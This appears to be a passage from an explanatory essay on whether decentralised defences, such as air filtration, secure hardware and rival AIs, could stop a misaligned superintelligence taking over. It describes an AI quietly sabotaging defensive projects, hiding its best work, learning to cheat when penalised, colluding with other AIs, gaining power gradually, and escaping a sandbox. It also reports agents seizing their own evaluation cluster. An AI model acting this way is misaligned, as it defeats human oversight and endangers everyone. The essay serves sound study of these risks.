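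Quarantine would cut transmission threefold only if two-thirds of the transmission that happens without it came after the warning, and if everyone warned avoided all contact with other people. If only half did, quarantine would prevent a third of infections, cutting transmission by a factor of 1.5. The immune boost is the hardest of the three to judge because it has to work against a disease nobody has seen before.

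Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't overlap. Suppose an infected person would infect 15 people in public places and 3 at home. Clean air in public places prevents nine-tenths of the infections there, leaving 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 infections, a fourfold cut. Quarantine alone prevents four-fifths of the public infections but none at home, leaving 3 + 3 = 6, a threefold cut. With both measures, public infections fall to 15 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.3, but the 3 at home remain. The total is 3.3, more than twice the 1.5 that multiplication predicts. Adding the immune boost reduces it to 2.2, so the outbreak keeps growing.

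Partial uptake weakens the defences in a similar way. If a measure that cuts transmission by a factor f covers a share u of the population, it multiplies transmission by

1 − u + u/f.

The table applies this to all three measures, assuming that they don't overlap and that people's use of each is independent of their use of the others. The last column assumes 1,000 initial cases and five days per round of infection, and doesn't account for the slowdown as fewer people remain to infect.

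| Share covered by each measure | Reproduction number | Time for a round of infection to reach 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4 weeks |
| 50% | 6.3 | 6 weeks |
| 75% | 3.0 | 10 weeks |
| 90% | 1.6 | 23 weeks |
| 100% | 1 | Never |

Even 90 per cent coverage wouldn't stop such a disease, but it would give people more than four extra months to detect it and respond. Defences that fail to contain an outbreak could therefore still save many lives, if somebody is watching for unknown viruses. Coverage of 50 per cent cuts transmission nearly threefold, which would stop ordinary flu.

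In practice, people who buy filters would also tend to buy tests. If the same half of the world adopted every measure and the other half adopted none, an infected person in the unprotected half would still infect about nine others there, so rich countries could be well protected while the disease spread freely elsewhere.

A superintelligence could also study the defences before it attacked. One commenter, Viliam, expects it to choose a weapon that the most popular filters miss and to attack in several other ways on the same day. Buterin admits that his argument doesn't cover tiny killer drones or mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. But he thinks neither could produce the sudden, complete victory in the scenario.

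### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo accepts that people could defeat any particular attack if a trustworthy rival AI helped them prepare carefully for it, but he expects no such rival to exist. In his account of the scenario, by 2028 the leading companies have bought, absorbed or crushed their competitors, and AIs belonging to OpenBrain or DeepCent do nearly all advanced research. People would therefore be asking the attacker to design their filters and sensors. It could run dozens of impressive defensive projects and quietly neglect the few that would have stopped it. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, makes much the same objection.

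Tom Davidson, who is more hopeful, suggests a way to catch an AI withholding its best work. A company would ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts separately list 50. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI to stop. Davidson doubts that a company would go to this much trouble.

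This comparison can reveal only omissions that people can notice, so it would miss an idea that no human expert would have had. The training might also backfire. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency, warns that AI models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

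Kokotajlo compares the AI's position with that of OpenAI today. Many people would like OpenAI to adopt rules that stop its leaders from gaining unaccountable power, and outside experts could easily list ten good ones. OpenAI can ignore the list without anyone concluding that it is evil, because people disagree about what it ought to do. Lukas Finnveden replied that OpenAI would respond if the US government and most of civil society demanded this, and that a company's power over its own AI is closer to theirs. Kokotajlo agreed that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different position. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who didn't. So Davidson's method might help a company that already had doubts, but not one that saw no reason to check.

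Thane Ruthenis doubts that people could use anything a superintelligence gave them. He was discussing bargains in which an AI would supply tools for checking that it kept its word. He argues that even if people insisted on mathematical proofs, the AI would exploit mistakes in the program that checked them, or mislead people about what the tools did.

Ruthenis's objection is convincing for a new vaccine or an AI adviser, which people would have to take largely on trust, but much less so for an air filter. Anyone can use an instrument made before the AI existed to measure how many particles pass through a filter, whoever designed the filter. Defenders who can't trust the best designer should therefore prefer equipment whose whole function they can measure, even if it performs less well.

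Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, questions whether people would build the defences even if they could. He had not yet read Buterin's essay and was repeating a general challenge to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead. He asks why, if they are right, nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He adds that even Covid did not lead governments to end laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences.

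Mozilla's use of AI to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox in 2026 is a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's pessimism, but Mozilla had a reason to fix its own product. When the owner of an office building pays for cleaner air, much of the benefit goes to people whom the workers would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Yudkowsky's pessimism seems better justified for defences like this, which include most defences against disease.

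### Armies, police and slow construction

Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden knockout blow. But he also objects that France could have a power grid and networks that no superintelligence could hack and still lose the war, because it would have to beat robots and drones from the American and Chinese economies under the AI's command.

Buterin's first condition, that no single AI controls everyone's security forces, is meant to prevent this. Finnveden doubts that local police could stand up to a national military, so he suggests dividing the military, with AIs from different companies running different units. Kokotajlo replies that the United States could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the country down against China, officials would already believe that OpenBrain's AI was safe, and the AI would be extremely good at lobbying.

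They also disagree about how far protecting people can replace hunting down threats. Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves", because an AI would have much to gain by capturing a central force powerful enough to hunt every threat. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is practical, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't put everybody in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that people will be safe only if the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy.

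Davidson's strongest point is that armies take time to build. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose, but Davidson answers that six months hardly matters if a takeover needs years of construction. Suppose the leader needs three years to build its army and the defenders need two to build their defences. Defenders who start six months late would still finish six months before the army is ready. If the army took only one year, they would finish 18 months after it.

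This reply holds only if the attack needs large factories. Hacking and persuasion do not, and Kokotajlo warns that a stronger AI might use its lead to sabotage the defences or find a plan that its rival had missed. People would also have to notice an army being built and see it as a threat, but in the scenario the governments believe that the robots are theirs.

### Whether rival AIs would join forces

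Having several superintelligences would help people only if at least one took their side. Finnveden argues that if they were all misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their makers never intended, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

Suppose four companies each have an 80 per cent chance of producing a misaligned AI. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that all four AIs would be misaligned would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If a single flaw in the companies' shared training methods decided all four outcomes, the chance would be 80 per cent. Demski expects the outcome to be closer to the second case, because even hundreds of companies would use similar methods and data.

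Davidson asks why a misaligned AI would make a deal with other AIs when it could make one with people. A single defector could expose the rest. People can also offer a contract under a legal system they already intend to uphold, which conspirators can't. A group of AIs that planned to break the law and deceive everyone would have less reason to trust one another's promises, much as revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win.

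Finnveden favours offering AIs such deals but doesn't expect them to be reliable. He thinks people are unlikely to promise a large share of all future resources, and may be unable to judge which AI is telling the truth once the arguments become too complicated. He also expects the AIs to make sure that each keeps some bargaining power after the takeover, so none has to rely on promises. Davidson concedes that superintelligences would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, but that people might well not.

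They agree that much depends on what the AI wants. Some AIs might get most of what they value from a modest amount of money or computing power, which a few people could credibly promise. An AI that always wanted more would have far less reason to accept such a deal.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 gives some evidence about cooperation between AIs. Christiano notes that the OpenAI agents under test took over the computer cluster running their evaluation, and he thinks the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't see people as obstacles. The agents all came from one company, so the incident shows that copies of an AI can act together without permission, but not that rival companies' AIs would.

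### Deterrence by partial failure

Buterin argues that an AI in a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail might deter it from trying. He doesn't claim that people would win a biological war against it.

To see what this requires, count complete control as worth 1 to the AI and a failed attack as worth 0. Let w be the value of carrying on as it is, and p the chance that an attack succeeds. The AI gains by attacking only if

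p > w.

An AI that expected to get 90 per cent of what it wanted by waiting would attack only if its chance of success were above 90 per cent. Defences that lowered that chance from 95 to 80 per cent would deter it, even though they would probably fail in an actual attack. But if the AI expected its owners to replace it next month, waiting might get it only 10 per cent of what it wanted, and the same defences would not deter it.

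Deterrence also requires that the AI lose something if it fails. Filters and secure computers might save people's lives, but unless the survivors could then shut down the AI's data centres or destroy its factories, the AI could try again. This is a reason to keep some means of switching off large amounts of computing power, in addition to protective defences.

Kokotajlo agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, which was kept short and simple. He still thinks that an AI trusted by its company and the US government would be more skilled than its opponents and start from a stronger position. Such an AI could also avoid the risk of an attack by gaining power gradually, as governments and companies handed it more of their decisions. Deterrence would then keep people alive, but they would no longer be in charge.

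### What 2026 showed about the leader's head start

Much of the dispute depends on how far ahead the leading AI is, how many others are close behind, and how quickly people can install defences. Kokotajlo said in 2025 that he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

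The leading AI companies have stayed close so far. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of general ability and trailed it by three points on another index. Google released new models at about the same time. But published scores may hide a larger lead, because companies also use models they haven't released. A three-month lead would also matter more if AI sped up research.

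Open-weight models have stayed within months of the leading models on general tests but lag badly on some dangerous skills. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* cites a British and American government evaluation from July that tested how well AIs could attack software. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2. The gap may be partly deliberate, because Moonshot limits what its models learn about such attacks. Defenders who relied on open-weight models would still face much stronger attackers.

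No company has absorbed the others, which currently supports Buterin's view. Even Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has helped develop a scenario with more competitors, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, which opens in early 2027 with a four-way race. But having several rivals only helps if their AIs would not all fail in the same way or collude, and competition between today's companies is little evidence either way.

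### How quickly people installed defences

Evidence about deployment mostly favours the pessimists. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated other software that depends on it. A defender may need a committee's approval to change a single machine, while an attacker using AI can prepare attacks on tens of thousands of machines without anyone's permission.

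Hurried defence also causes trouble. Mowshowitz reports a rise in computer failures in November 2026 that the affected organisations said were not attacks. AI had overloaded some of the systems, and the rush to install security fixes had crashed others.

Governments and companies can agree on a warning quickly, but replacing the encryption in old equipment will take far longer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that within days of Anthropic's lattice papers, three US government bodies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption.

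Progress against disease is harder to see. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that the United States adopted a national policy in November on screening nucleic acids, the DNA and RNA that laboratories order from suppliers. Screening may stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus, but it doesn't clean the air once a virus is spreading. Buterin has put $40 million into secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to iProUP. That is generous for research, but it comes to half a cent per person worldwide, so equipping the world's buildings to clean their air would take far larger sums, from public funds.

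### Where the disputants stood by late 2026

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that more time would help. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen called for the major powers to agree to develop superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of in a single year. Kokotajlo told Axios for *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society longer to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. The same delay would help Buterin's defences, because their main weakness is that they are slow to deploy.

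In 2025 Buterin favoured slowing AI down, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no exemption for armed forces. By November 2026 he thought attempts to slow it were hopeless, according to *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026). But he has not given up on defence. In September he said he was staking about 90 per cent of his wealth on AI not destroying the security of cryptocurrency. A month later he wrote that the world needed as much time as possible to check old code and prove new code correct before the most powerful attacks arrived.

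Christiano told his audience in November that an out-of-control group of AIs might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in two if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at about 8 or 9 per cent. The two estimates rest on different assumptions about how people will behave, so they aren't directly comparable. But if Christiano is right about 2027, few of the defences Buterin wants could be in place by then.

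The latest dispute is over whether well-meaning companies should try to stay ahead. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen, according to Mowshowitz in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander therefore wants to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C. Companies that take safety seriously would extend their lead, pause together just before their AI became too dangerous, and use the time gained to make it safe. They would release it shortly before less careful rivals caught up.

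Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to an open bid for dominance, because both plans have people who consider themselves the good side race to build the most powerful AI first. He has only "medium confidence" in his view. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his further objection that if several companies adopted Plan C, each might treat the others as the threat it had to outrun.

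Alexander's Plan C works better the further ahead the careful companies are, because a longer lead gives them a longer pause, whereas Buterin's scattered defences work better when nobody is far ahead. A long lead would be disastrous for those defences if the leader's AI turned out to be misaligned. Under Plan C, everyone else's safety would depend on a few companies correctly judging their own AI, and OpenBrain gets that judgment wrong in *AI 2027*.

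Buterin has suggested a compromise, a "transparent sandbox" in which the parameters of a powerful AI would be physically divided among several countries. No single organisation could then easily obtain the whole model, and if the model needed every part to run, any one country could stop it by withdrawing. The AI would have to break into every site to copy itself elsewhere. But people would have to divide the model before it became dangerous, and the leading company would have to agree to give up sole control.
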